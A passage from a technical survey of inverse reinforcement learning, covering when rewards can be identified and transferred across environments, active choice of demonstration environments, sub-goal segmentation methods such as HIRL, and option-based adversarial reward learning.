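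An adversarial reward tends to explain behaviour only near the current policy and to lose the signal it gave earlier policies, so it may not usefully guide a new policy trained from scratch. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. In the continuous tasks they also made g a linear function of its inputs, which leaves it little capacity to encode anything complicated.

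### Gaps in the theorem, and attempts to close them

The proof of Theorem 5.1 has a weak step when transitions are random. That step requires F to be equal at every state that s can lead to, but the equation only requires the average of F to be the same for every action. If both actions at A led to B or C with equal probability, we could not infer from the expert's choice of action whether it prefers B or C, even though B and C are linked.

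Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the extreme case of an environment with a single action and random moves between all states. Every state links to every other, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Their corrected theorem requires either deterministic transitions or, in each state, as many independent actions as there are possible next states. Under that condition, the observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states link. They also show that a state-only reward that explains a given policy may not exist, because it must satisfy one equation for each state and action with only one unknown per state. An observer who knows the expert's policy can therefore check whether any state-only reward explains it.

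Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a different correction in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace decomposability with the condition that the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They argue for this condition with a three-state environment in which the middle state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3 and the outer two are absorbing. All three states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of 2.

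This condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying the reward, so Cao and colleagues' version is the one to rely on. P averages over the expert's actions, which loses the information in how the expert chooses between them. Zhang and colleagues' example has the same transitions as A, B and C with a waiting action, if the expert picks each action a third of the time. When the three moves are separate actions, Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that the reward can be identified, even though the rank is only 1. Conversely, an environment with one action and random moves between all states passes the rank test, but the expert's behaviour there reveals nothing about the reward.

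*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the recovery result requires f to reach the global optimum, which AIRL does not guarantee. This limitation applies even if the theorem is correct.

Researchers have also reported poor transfer after replacing AIRL's policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and includes an entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues explain this by deriving an extra term that appears in the recovered reward when the expert maximises plain reward but the learner maximises reward plus entropy. The term contains the log-probabilities of the expert's next actions, which depend on the training dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an optimiser that has no entropy bonus in its objective, then using SAC to train the new policy. The extra term comes from the mismatch,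 though, so it would vanish if the expert also maximised entropy, as Fu and colleagues' theory assumes. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) likewise attributes AIRL's limited transfer to the variance of the reinforcement learning inside it, not to the framework itself.

### Everything that one environment leaves open

When the true reward may depend on actions, restricting g to states is no longer an option, and the observer needs to know which rewards fit. Cao and colleagues answer this exactly for a maximum-entropy expert with policy π. Pick any function v(s) at all. There is then exactly one reward under which π is optimal and v is the value function:

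r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ is the weight on entropy. The policy therefore gives no information about the value function, and the observer has one free number per state. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

Without further information, one option is to average over all these rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose this as a compromise between picking any reward that fits and preparing for the worst one. The set of compatible rewards is unbounded, so averaging requires limits. They show that the usual limit, keeping every reward between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before any data are observed. They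 limit the values and advantages instead, which gives every policy the same weight. The average, or *centroid*, then has a simple formula, which is log π(a|s) up to scale for a maximum-entropy expert who visits every state.

This is the same function that AIRL's plain discriminator settles on. An agent that plans with it behaves optimally in the original environment, but in the example the function assigns about −9 to action 1 at A and about 0 to action 2, so the agent fails the swap. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They reversed the effects of the arrow actions on a 10 × 10 grid, and the resulting policies replayed the expert's actions as far as possible. Replaying actions may be a sensible default when the new environment only adds a restriction, such as cells that the agent may not enter, but it is a poor one when the actions themselves work differently, as they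 do on a robot with a different body.

### Watching the expert in a second environment

A second environment can supply the missing information. Suppose the observer sees the expert take action 2 before the swap and action 1 after it. This rules out a reward for action 2 itself. Writing out Cao and colleagues' formula for both environments and setting the two expressions for r equal determines r except for a constant that applies everywhere and the overall level of reward at A, to which the agent never returns.

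In general, each state and action gives one equation, and the unknowns are the two value functions, each with one number per state. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equations determine both value functions up to constants. The reward is then known up to a constant, even if it depends on actions. The environments may differ in their dynamics or only in the discount factor. For one standard continuous problem, a linear system with a quadratic reward and Gaussian noise, two different discount factors are always enough.

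Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the action's transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The condition held, and they recovered the reward, in a 100-cell grid where random noise replaced the intended move 20% of the time for one expert and 40% for the other.

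They also found a case where no number of experts is enough to recover the full reward. An *exogenous variable* changes by its own rule, regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does. If the "cancel" event that sends the Reacher arm to a different ball occurs at random, a penalty of 100 for every moment the cancel signal is on would not change any decision, because the arm cannot influence the signal. No demonstration can therefore reveal whether the expert's reward includes that penalty. This gap is harmless as long as the arm cannot influence the signal, but it would matter for an arm that could switch the signal off.

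Rolland and colleagues therefore seek a reward that works in a new environment, even if it is not the true reward. Every reward that fits two experts will produce an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. They tested this on a grid with 400 states in which a random wind pushes the agent. The reward was not identifiable, but after four experts with different wind patterns, adding more gave no further information about it. The recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

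Knowing which features make up the reward also helps to identify it. In an economic model of a firm's investment, again with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, but identification required 799. Rolland and colleagues could recover the reward exactly once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment).

### How different the environments have to be

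The rank test gives only a pass or fail, and it assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can badly mislead an observer who has only demonstrations. In their two-state example, the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Actions have no effect in the first environment, and in the second, one action changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. Yet the *negative* of the true reward explains the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly, since neither expert can do much to pursue its goal. In a third environment where actions do matter, an agent trained on the negated reward steers away from the state it should seek.

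They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. For each environment, the possible shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, like a line or plane through the origin. Perfect demonstrations in one environment narrow the reward to a copy of that subspace shifted to pass through the true reward. With two environments, the true reward lies where the two copies cross. Imperfect data thickens each copy into a slab. If the slabs are nearly parallel, they overlap in a long region that contains very different rewards. A wider angle makes the overlap smaller. *Principal angles* extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. The smallest is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the second smallest, θ₂, measures how much the two environments differ.

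If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then a policy trained on that reward in *any* environment loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

by the true reward, where η and σ are constants that depend on the type of entropy bonus and on the problem. An angle of 60° makes sin²(θ₂/2) equal to 0.25, and an angle of 6° makes it about 0.0027, so the bound is about 90 times worse for the more similar pair. For a single expert, there is a weaker guarantee. The reward transfers approximately to dynamics close to the expert's, where the largest principal angle measures closeness.

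These are worst-case bounds and can be very loose. With the standard entropy bonus, the constant grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The pattern still appeared in experiments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two experts in a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, and tested it under a south wind and with the actions relabelled. Both kinds of transfer improved as the training winds grew stronger and the angle widened. But the experiments used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, far more than anyone would collect from a person guiding a robot arm.

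### Choosing where to watch

Changing an environment is often easier than collecting a demonstration. A laboratory can put a heavier object in a robot's gripper in a minute, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. For this reason, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration.

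The observer has a fixed list of environments and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. For each environment, the algorithm computes an information matrix, which measures how strongly the best policy there would respond to a small change in the weights. If a change would make no difference, as with potential shaping, demonstrations in that environment provide no information about it. The method has two phases:

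1. **Warm-up.** The expert performs in each environment in turn, round-robin, until the estimate of the weights is good enough to predict which environments are informative.
2. **Active phase.** In each round the algorithm compares what every environment could add with what it already knows, and asks for a demonstration where this *information gain* is largest. It then re-estimates the weights.

Suppose the observer has 10 units of information about the first of two weights and 1 unit about the second. Environment X would add 2 units about the first, and environment Y would add 1 unit about the second. The gain is 2/10 = 0.2 for X and 1/1 = 1 for Y, so the algorithm chooses Y, although X would add more information in total.

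Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the worst loss over the listed environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the loss therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee it takes about four times as many. The number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. For an environment not on the list, there may be an additional error that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

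In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. The environments differed from each other to a similar degree in some sets and unevenly in others. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments.

| Method | Worst loss × 100, even differences | Worst loss × 100, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
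| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Active choice helps most when some environments are much more informative than others. Among the single-environment methods, the unrestricted learned reward transferred worse than the copied policy.

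Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a set of 100 mazes. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 to reach the loss that took 100 when the expert worked through the mazes in turn. The two-phase version, which has the guarantee, caught up after about 60, so the warm-up was probably longer than necessary. The algorithm often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. When such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, and the observer can infer that no reachable square is better than another.

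These results apply to finite sets of states and to rewards that are linear in features the observer already knows. The theory also assumes the expert is optimal with a known degree of randomness, although a small departure from this adds only a proportionate error. The largest maze had 49 squares. The algorithm has to find an optimal policy for every environment in which the expert has performed. For a robot arm, each of those policies would require a full training run, and someone would have to supply the features. Villin and colleagues suggest taking the features from the last hidden layer of a neural network but have not tried it.

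## Dividing demonstrations into segments with a sub-goal each

No reward that depends only on position explains a path that touches red at 0.2 and then blue at 0.8. But the expert moves as if its only reward were at 0.2 until it reaches red, and as if its only reward were at 0.8 after that. An observer who knew where to cut the path could replace one complicated reward with two simple ones, each valid for one segment.

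The observer usually doesn't know where to divide a demonstration or how many segments it contains. The methods described here for inferring both date mainly from 2012 to 2018, and many of their tests used small grids or robot data that researchers had first divided into cells.

### Sorting moves by sub-goal

In 2012, Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating each recorded state and action as a separate observation and sorting the observations into groups, each with its own sub-goal. A sub-goal g is a single state, and its reward is a positive constant at g and zero everywhere else. If the expert is pursuing g, the probability of action a in state s is

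P(a | s, g) = exp(αQ\*(s, a; g)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s, b; g)),

where Q\*(s, a; g) is the value of a for an agent whose only reward is at g, the sum runs over all actions b, and α measures how reliably the expert picks the best action.

The number of groups need not be chosen in advance because the method uses a Dirichlet-process prior, a probability distribution over groupings with any number of groups. In the form Michini and How use, called the Chinese restaurant process, an observation joins an existing group with probability n/(N − 1 + η) and starts a new one with probability η/(N − 1 + η). Here N is the total number of observations, n is the number of other observations in the group, and a larger η makes new groups more likely. An observation is more likely to join a larger group, so the prior favours explanations with few sub-goals.

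There are far too many possible groupings to check them all. The algorithm therefore uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. For every state the expert visited, compute Q\* for a reward at that state. Only these states can be sub-goals.
2. Put all the observations in one group and give it a random sub-goal.
3. Redraw each group's sub-goal, with probability proportional to its prior times the likelihoods of all the group's observations.
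4. Redraw each observation's group, with probability proportional to the prior times the likelihood.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, discard the early rounds, and keep the most probable result.

The red-then-blue path has six moves. Suppose the sampler has put the two moves towards red in one group and three of the four moves towards blue in another, and must now reassign the remaining move, which goes right from 0.5. Let each sub-goal give a reward of 1 on arrival, with γ = 0.9, α = 10 and η = 1. If the sub-goal is blue, going right reaches it in two steps and has a value of 0.9, while going left first takes four steps and has a value of about 0.73. The likelihood of going right is then 1/(1 + e^(−1.71)) ≈ 0.847. If the sub-goal is red, the values are swapped and the likelihood is 0.153. Suppose the sampler draws 0.65 as the sub-goal of a possible new group.

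| Group | Prior weight | Likelihood of going right | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, at 0.2 | 2 | 0.153 | 0.31 | 8.2% |
| Blue, at 0.8 | 3 | 0.847 | 2.54 | 68.4% |
| New group, at 0.65 | 1 | 0.870 | 0.87 | 23.4% |

The move most likely joins the blue group. The expert's other move from 0.5, to the left, most likely stays in the red group, so the two moves no longer contradict each other.

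Step 3 leaves more doubt about where a sub-goal lies. The red group contains two moves to the left, from 0.5 and from 0.35. If all five visited positions are equally likely to be the sub-goal beforehand, and an agent already at a candidate is indifferent between its moves, then 0.2 has a probability of 57% and 0.35 has 34%. A second identical demonstration raises the probability of 0.2 to 74%, whereas repeating the same path added nothing with a single reward for position.

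Michini and How tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with noisy moves. In one task, the expert visited three sub-goals in turn. The sampler found their correct locations within 100 rounds but had not settled on a sub-goal for some ambiguous moves. In another task, the expert visited four sub-goals and ended where it had begun. The new method found all four, while three earlier IRL algorithms, which each infer a single reward, failed to converge. When the expert followed a single reward, the new method performed about as well as the other three.

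### From a grid to a quadrotor and a car

Step 1 requires solving one planning problem for each state in the demonstrations, which takes a lot of computation when the state space is large. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to reduce this computation. Real-time dynamic programming computes values only for states near the demonstrations. Action comparison replaces Q\* with a comparison between the demonstrated action a and a_g, the action an existing controller would take if given g as its target. The likelihood is then proportional to exp(−α‖a − a_g‖²), so neither states nor actions have to be discrete.

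For a quadrotor, the controller can be as simple as "move straight towards the sub-goal g". In one test, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor along a path with four corners while cameras recorded its position. The method found one sub-goal at each corner, and a working quadrotor then flew to them in order.

A later version spreads each reward smoothly around its goal state and estimates Q\* from a limited set of sample states. It needs a model of the dynamics but no ready-made controller. From 30 seconds of a person driving a radio-controlled car, it found six sub-goals, corresponding to stopping, driving straight, and turning left or right with or without drifting. Each sub-goal was a combination of velocity, turning rate and wheel speed, with no fixed position.

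The Dirichlet process lets the data influence the number of sub-goals, but the number also depends on η and on α, which represents how skilled the observer assumes the driver to be. In a recording of right turns with three different radii, the method found one sub-goal when α was below 10, about three when it was between 10 and 60, and more above that. As α increases, the method interprets more of the variation in the driving as intentional rather than clumsy.

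### Using place and time to decide which sub-goal is active

The grouping does not depend on when each move occurred, so shuffling the six moves of the red-then-blue path would not change the result. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* that the model therefore predicts the sub-goal of a new move only from the number of past moves in each group. It does not use the agent's position or anything else that has happened so far.

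In the example, two moves belong to red and four to blue, so blue is always twice as likely to be the sub-goal. Ignoring the chance of a new sub-goal, the predicted probability of going left at the start is ⅓ × 0.847 + ⅔ × 0.153 ≈ 0.38, so the model would probably skip red even though it has identified both targets.

Michini and How suggest following the sub-goals as waypoints in the order they appear in the demonstration. This works for a single demonstration, but the order is used only after the grouping is finished, so it cannot help correct the grouping. Šošić and colleagues also point out that this approach cannot be applied to several demonstrations whose timing does not match.

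Their own method builds place or time into the prior. Each item links to one other item, usually a nearby one, or to itself, and items connected by a chain of links share a sub-goal. In the time version, the items are moves, and nearby means close in time. This version suits the red-then-blue path because the two moves before red form one run and the four after it form another. An isolated odd move tends to be grouped with its neighbours and treated as noise.

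In the place version, the items are states, and the distance between two states is the expected number of steps from one to the other. Each state has exactly one sub-goal, so this version fails on the red-then-blue path, where the expert leaves 0.5 in both directions and one of those moves has to count as a mistake. Adding the memory bit to the state would remove the conflict, but the observer would have to know what to remember.

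Šošić and colleagues changed the likelihood as well. The original formula, like the maximum-entropy model, is sensitive to the scale of the reward. Walls also distort the estimate. If an expert walks straight up a grid, the original formula gives high probability to goals in the top corners, because an agent there keeps bouncing off the walls and back onto the reward. The new likelihood replaces Q\* with

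(Q\* − lowest Q\* in that state) / (highest Q\* − lowest Q\*),

which is 1 for the best action and 0 for the worst. The size of the reward no longer matters, and the walls matter less. On the line, however, goals at 0.65 and 0.8 now explain a move to the right from 0.5 equally well. The formula no longer prefers the nearer goal merely because it is near.

### Good predictions without real sub-goals

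Dividing a task into sub-goals can help predict behaviour even when the expert has no sub-goals. Šošić and colleagues generated random environments with 100 states and 10 actions and varied how many states carried a reward. The expert took the best action 90% of the time. When few states had rewards, both the original method and the place version did much better than maximum-entropy and maximum-margin IRL. When many states had rewards, the original method did much worse, but the place version still beat the alternatives.

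This result is useful for prediction, but it weakens any claim that the inferred sub-goals are what the expert wants. As Šošić and colleagues note, the place version can reproduce any optimal memoryless policy, if necessary by giving every state its own sub-goal. They also scored the reconstructed policies in the environments where the expert had acted, so the result does not show that the sub-goals would transfer to new dynamics.

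Their robot experiment tests the sub-goal locations more directly. A person guided a seven-joint KUKA arm by hand through eight kinds of motion. Šošić and colleagues kept only the horizontal position of the arm's end, divided the surface into one-centimetre cells, and reduced the movements to eight directions. They then marked the sub-goals by hand. Compared with the original method, the time version reduced the typical distance between the marked and inferred sub-goals by more than 70% on average, and in most tasks the remaining error was about the size of a cell.

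The method still requires discrete states and actions. Its hardest step, like that of Michini and How's method, requires Q\* for every possible sub-goal. Šošić and colleagues suggest using the approximations developed for the earlier method.

### Skills that recur and follow one another

Some parts of a task have no target state. *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators* (Ranchod, 2017) gives the example of an agent that has to reach a flag without entering a swamp. A reward at the flag specifies the destination but not the need to avoid the swamp. A quadcopter that has to keep away from hoops has no destination.

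Ranchod's method, nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation, therefore learns a full reward function for each segment. It assumes that the same skill can appear in several demonstrations, and it does not fix the number of skills in advance. The skills are linked by a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved variable, here the skill in use, changes from step to step with fixed probabilities. If the arm usually moves to blue after finishing red, the model learns a high probability for that change. It can also learn that a skill tends to continue for many steps, which discourages unnecessary segment boundaries.

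In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the next skill depends only on the current one. That is enough for the sequence red, blue, but not for red, blue, red, green, because whether blue or green follows red depends on whether it is the first or second visit to red, which the current skill doesn't indicate.

Full reward functions also take a lot of computation to learn. Michini and How's method can compute its values once, before sampling starts, because its list of possible rewards is fixed. According to Šošić and colleagues, Ranchod and others' 2015 method, an earlier version of reward segmentation, has to run IRL several times in each round of sampling.

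Ranchod extended the method to continuous states and learned the transition model from data instead of requiring it in advance. The tests included a simulated robot arm that alternately fetched two objects and a physical robot that made drinks. This setting is closer to continuous control than a grid is, but errors in the learned model can affect the inferred rewards, because a wrongly predicted movement may make a sensible action look like a poor way to reach the goal.

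### Finding switches in the motion itself

In *HIRL*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016) look for segment boundaries before learning any reward. They assume that motion within a segment is roughly linear, meaning xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ plus noise, where x is a vector of state features and A is a fixed matrix. A controller that steers towards one target region after another produces this kind of motion, so a change in A suggests that the expert has started on a new sub-goal.

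Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning (HIRL) has five steps:

1. Collect short windows of consecutive states from all the demonstrations and fit them with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, leaving the number of Gaussians open.
2. Mark a switch wherever the best-fitting Gaussian changes.
3. Pool the switches from all the demonstrations and cluster them by place and time. Each cluster becomes a sub-goal region.
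4. Give the learner a progress vector v with one bit per sub-goal. A bit changes from 0 to 1 when the learner enters that region, provided the bit before it is already 1.
5. Run maximum-entropy IRL with the reward f(s, a)·θ_f + v·θ_s, where f is a list of features and the weights θ are unknown.

On the line, the position falls by 0.15 at each step until the fingertip reaches red and rises by 0.15 afterwards, so the switch is at red. The single progress bit then matches the memory bit m that made the reward Markov, and HIRL has found it without a description of the task. Blue lies at the end of the recording, where there is no switch, so the weights on position have to account for it.

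Krishnan and colleagues tested HIRL by training new agents on the rewards it learned, usually from five demonstrations. In the motion-planning task, an agent on a grid had to reach two goals in order, with a narrow passage between them. In the parking task, a car with noisy steering had to back into a space between two obstacles. HIRL found two intermediate sub-goals in this task, which correspond to positioning the car and turning it before reversing. In the pendulum task, an agent had to swing a two-link arm above the horizontal.

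With five parking demonstrations and 1,250 practice runs, HIRL's agent parked successfully 93% of the time. The success rate was 60% for an agent trained on a single reward from ordinary IRL and 17% for a directly copied policy. Krishnan and colleagues then hid the car's speed, so that the right action could depend on what had happened earlier. After 2,000 runs, HIRL's agent reached 86%, while the other two stayed below 10%. On the pendulum, HIRL reached a 60% success rate 2.5 times faster, and direct copying needed 25 demonstrations to overtake it.

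The best average scores at any point in training give a more mixed picture.

| Reward used for training | Motion planning | Parking | Parking, speed hidden | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Single reward from IRL | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Distance to the next sub-goal | 1.83 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| HIRL | 1.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

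The motion-planning task had two goals, so a score near 1 suggests that the agent reached only one. When the car's speed was visible, ordinary IRL eventually did almost as well as HIRL, whose main advantage was faster learning. When the speed was hidden, ordinary IRL's best score of 0.44 is hard to reconcile with a success rate below 10%, so the exact size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain.

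The third row uses HIRL's sub-goals and their order but replaces the learned reward with a penalty for distance from the next sub-goal. This does about as well as HIRL except on the pendulum, so most of the benefit seems to come from finding the sub-goals and remembering progress rather than from the IRL step.

### A change in motion is not always a sub-goal

Krishnan and colleagues also built two tasks to show where HIRL goes wrong. In one, an agent tilts a table to roll a ball past obstacles. Every collision changes the ball's motion, so HIRL treats each collision as the end of a segment. Its best score was still higher than ordinary IRL's (0.72 against 0.42), but it learned more slowly. The other task was a maze with only one route. Ordinary IRL already reveals the route, and the extra sub-goals made learning 60% slower.

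A person's movements could mislead the method in similar ways. An arm that swings round an obstacle or slows down near a fragile object changes its motion without having reached a sub-goal. Requiring a switch to appear in many demonstrations removes random hesitations, but not switches caused by an obstacle that is always there.

The opposite error, missing a sub-goal, is harder to correct. Suppose the task is to touch red, then a green target at 0.5, then blue. The fastest path is the same as for red and then blue, because green lies on the way. Nothing changes at 0.5, so no method that uses only this path can discover the extra sub-goal. A demonstration that starts between green and blue would reveal it only if blue were also moved to the other side of green, because otherwise the expert would still pass through green after touching red. With blue at 0.35, for example, the expert would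 have to go past blue to green and then turn back.

### Sub-goals from the learner's uncertainty or from a person

All these methods choose sub-goals using only the expert's demonstrations. *Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2023) also uses the learner's uncertainty about its decisions along the expert's trajectory to choose the next sub-goal. The learner practises up to that point with a local reward, and the sub-goal changes as the learner improves. On the red-then-blue path, a learner that can already reach red might next receive a sub-goal just after the turn.

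Such sub-goals are useful for training, but they depend on what the learner finds difficult. Two learners could receive different sub-goals from the same demonstration, so an observer should not read them as a description of what the expert wants.

A person can also supply the sub-goals. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pan and colleagues have an expert mark important states in the demonstrations. The learner attempts the segments between these states and requests further demonstrations of any segment it performs poorly on. In tests on discrete path-planning tasks, this reduced the amount of demonstration data needed.

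A person can mark the green target that the motion does not reveal, and can ignore a meaningless collision. But people are imprecise about where segments begin and end. When Šošić and colleagues labelled the KUKA recordings by hand, the measured errors of both methods rose sharply around the changes of sub-goal, which they attribute partly to the subjectivity of the labels. Labelling by hand also takes time for every new task, which is one reason later work labels segments of robot video automatically.

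### Alternatives and conditions

A list of sub-goals can describe a sequence but cannot express a choice. Suppose the arm must touch either red or green and then blue, and half of the demonstrations use red while the other half use green. HIRL finds switches at both red and green and puts them in a single ordered list, say with red first. A learner that goes to green and then blue gets no credit for green, because the bit for red is still 0. The reward therefore favours touching both red and green, even though no demonstrator did so.

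*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) offers a partial remedy. It assigns each whole path, rather than each move, to an ordered list of sub-goals, and uses a Dirichlet process to leave the number of lists open. The example then has two lists, red–blue and green–blue. This keeps the order and allows alternatives, but does not represent the lists' shared ending. With two choices at each of three stages, the observer needs eight lists and enough demonstrations of each.

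Telling the lists apart also requires behaviour that differs enough. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) tested a related method that groups whole trajectories by the reward behind them. On a 10 × 10 grid with two kinds of expert, the method sorted all 20 trajectories correctly. With three kinds, it found the right number of groups, but its sorting scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, because the trajectories of different experts overlapped too much.

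Correct sorting did not guarantee correct rewards either. In the two-expert test, Katupilla and Lakshminath report an average distance of 1.36 between the true and recovered weight vectors, after scaling each to length 1. Two perpendicular vectors of that length would be only 1.41 apart, yet the paper describes the important weights as accurately recovered.

A hidden Markov model represents the choice between red and green more compactly. It can start with either skill with equal probability and then move to blue. Conditions are harder to represent. Suppose the arm must go to blue normally but to red if a cancel signal comes on, and the signal comes on in a fifth of the demonstrations. If the probabilities of changing skill do not depend on the signal, the model learns to choose red about 20% of the time, whether or not the signal is on. Ranchod's full reward functions could express the condition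 within a single skill if the signal were part of the state, but the observer would first have to know that the signal mattered.

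## Learning a separate reward for each skill

Bayesian segmentation requires solving a planning problem for every candidate sub-goal, which is impractical for a robot with continuous joints. Another approach is to jointly train neural networks for the skills, their rewards and the switching between them, using the adversarial methods that already work for a single reward.

### Options and the memory they carry

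An *option* is a skill defined by the set of states where the agent may start it, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and a termination function β(s), which gives the probability of stopping in state s. When an option stops, a higher-level policy, the *policy over options*, chooses the next one.

Two options are enough for the red-then-blue path. One moves left and stops at 0.2, and the other moves right and stops at 0.8. The higher policy starts the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.2. These rules depend only on position, yet the fingertip goes left on its first visit to 0.5 and right on its second, because a different option is running. The running option therefore serves the same purpose as the memory bit m.

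Some methods simplify training with *one-step options*, which stop after every action so that the higher-level policy chooses again. If that choice depends only on the current state, the policy keeps no memory of the previous option.

### A gated mixture of rewards

In 2018, Henderson, Chang and colleagues, in *OptionGAN*, added a reward to each option as a fourth component. Their method follows GAIL but uses only the expert's states. Each one-step option ω has a policy π_ω(a|s) and a discriminator r_ω(s), which estimates the probability that a state came from the expert. A gating network π_Ω(ω|s) assigns a weight to each option, and the same weights combine the rewards and the policies:

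R(s) = Σ_ω π_Ω(ω|s) r_ω(s) and π(a|s) = Σ_ω π_Ω(ω|s) π_ω(a|s).

If the weights in some state are 0.9 and 0.1 and the discriminators output 0.8 and 0.3, the combined output is 0.75. The learner's reward is the logarithm of this number.

The gate and the discriminators learn together by minimising the weighted sum of the discriminators' losses. Suppose two options have equal weights in a state and losses of 0.2 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.4, and training lowers it by shifting weight towards the first option. Eventually almost all the weight goes to one of the options. In 40 training runs, all one million sampled gate outputs were within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

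Henderson and colleagues compared this with a single state-only discriminator and policy that had the same number of hidden layers. In their transfer experiment, the experts moved under 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times Earth's gravity and supplied ten demonstrations each. The learner then had to move under normal gravity, for which it had no demonstrations.

| Task | Expert | Single reward | Two options | Four options |
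|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3779 | 3736 | 3641 | 3716 |
| HalfCheetah | 4157 | 3213 | 3715 | 3616 |
| Walker | 5529 | 4159 | 3859 | 4239 |
| Hopper, gravity changed | 3658 | 2775 | 3409 | 3464 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity changed | 4157 | 1296 | 1679 | 2219 |
| Walker, gravity changed | 4218 | 3230 | 3925 | 3769 |
| Humanoid chasing a moving target | 2822 | 1455 | 1869 | 2114 |

Options helped on all three tasks with changed gravity, but the results were mixed when gravity stayed the same. The gap in humanoid scores is uncertain because their standard errors range from 568 to 863.

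The learner trained under normal gravity from the start, while the discriminators were still learning, so the experiment does not test a finished reward. Like GAIL's classifier, the discriminators no longer encode a reward once the learner matches the expert, so there is none to reuse on another robot.

The combined reward also depends only on the state, because the gate does. OptionGAN therefore has no memory, and it can do no better than the coin-flipping copy on the red-then-blue path. Its options make a complicated function of the state easier to learn, but they don't let it express any task that a single function of the state couldn't.

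### One discriminator for each option

Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, keep the termination function and replace GAIL's classifier with AIRL's. The discriminator for option ω is

D_ω(s, a) = exp f_ω(s, a) / (exp f_ω(s, a) + π_ω(a|s)).

As in AIRL, the resulting score, f_ω(s, a) − log π_ω(a|s), trains the policy, here the option's own. To make the rewards transferable, the method also adopts AIRL's state-only reward:

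f_ω(s, a, s′) = r_ω(s) + γV_Ω(s′) − V_Ω(s).

V_Ω(s) is the value of state s averaged over the options the higher policy might choose there. Each option has its own reward r_ω, but they all share the shaping term.

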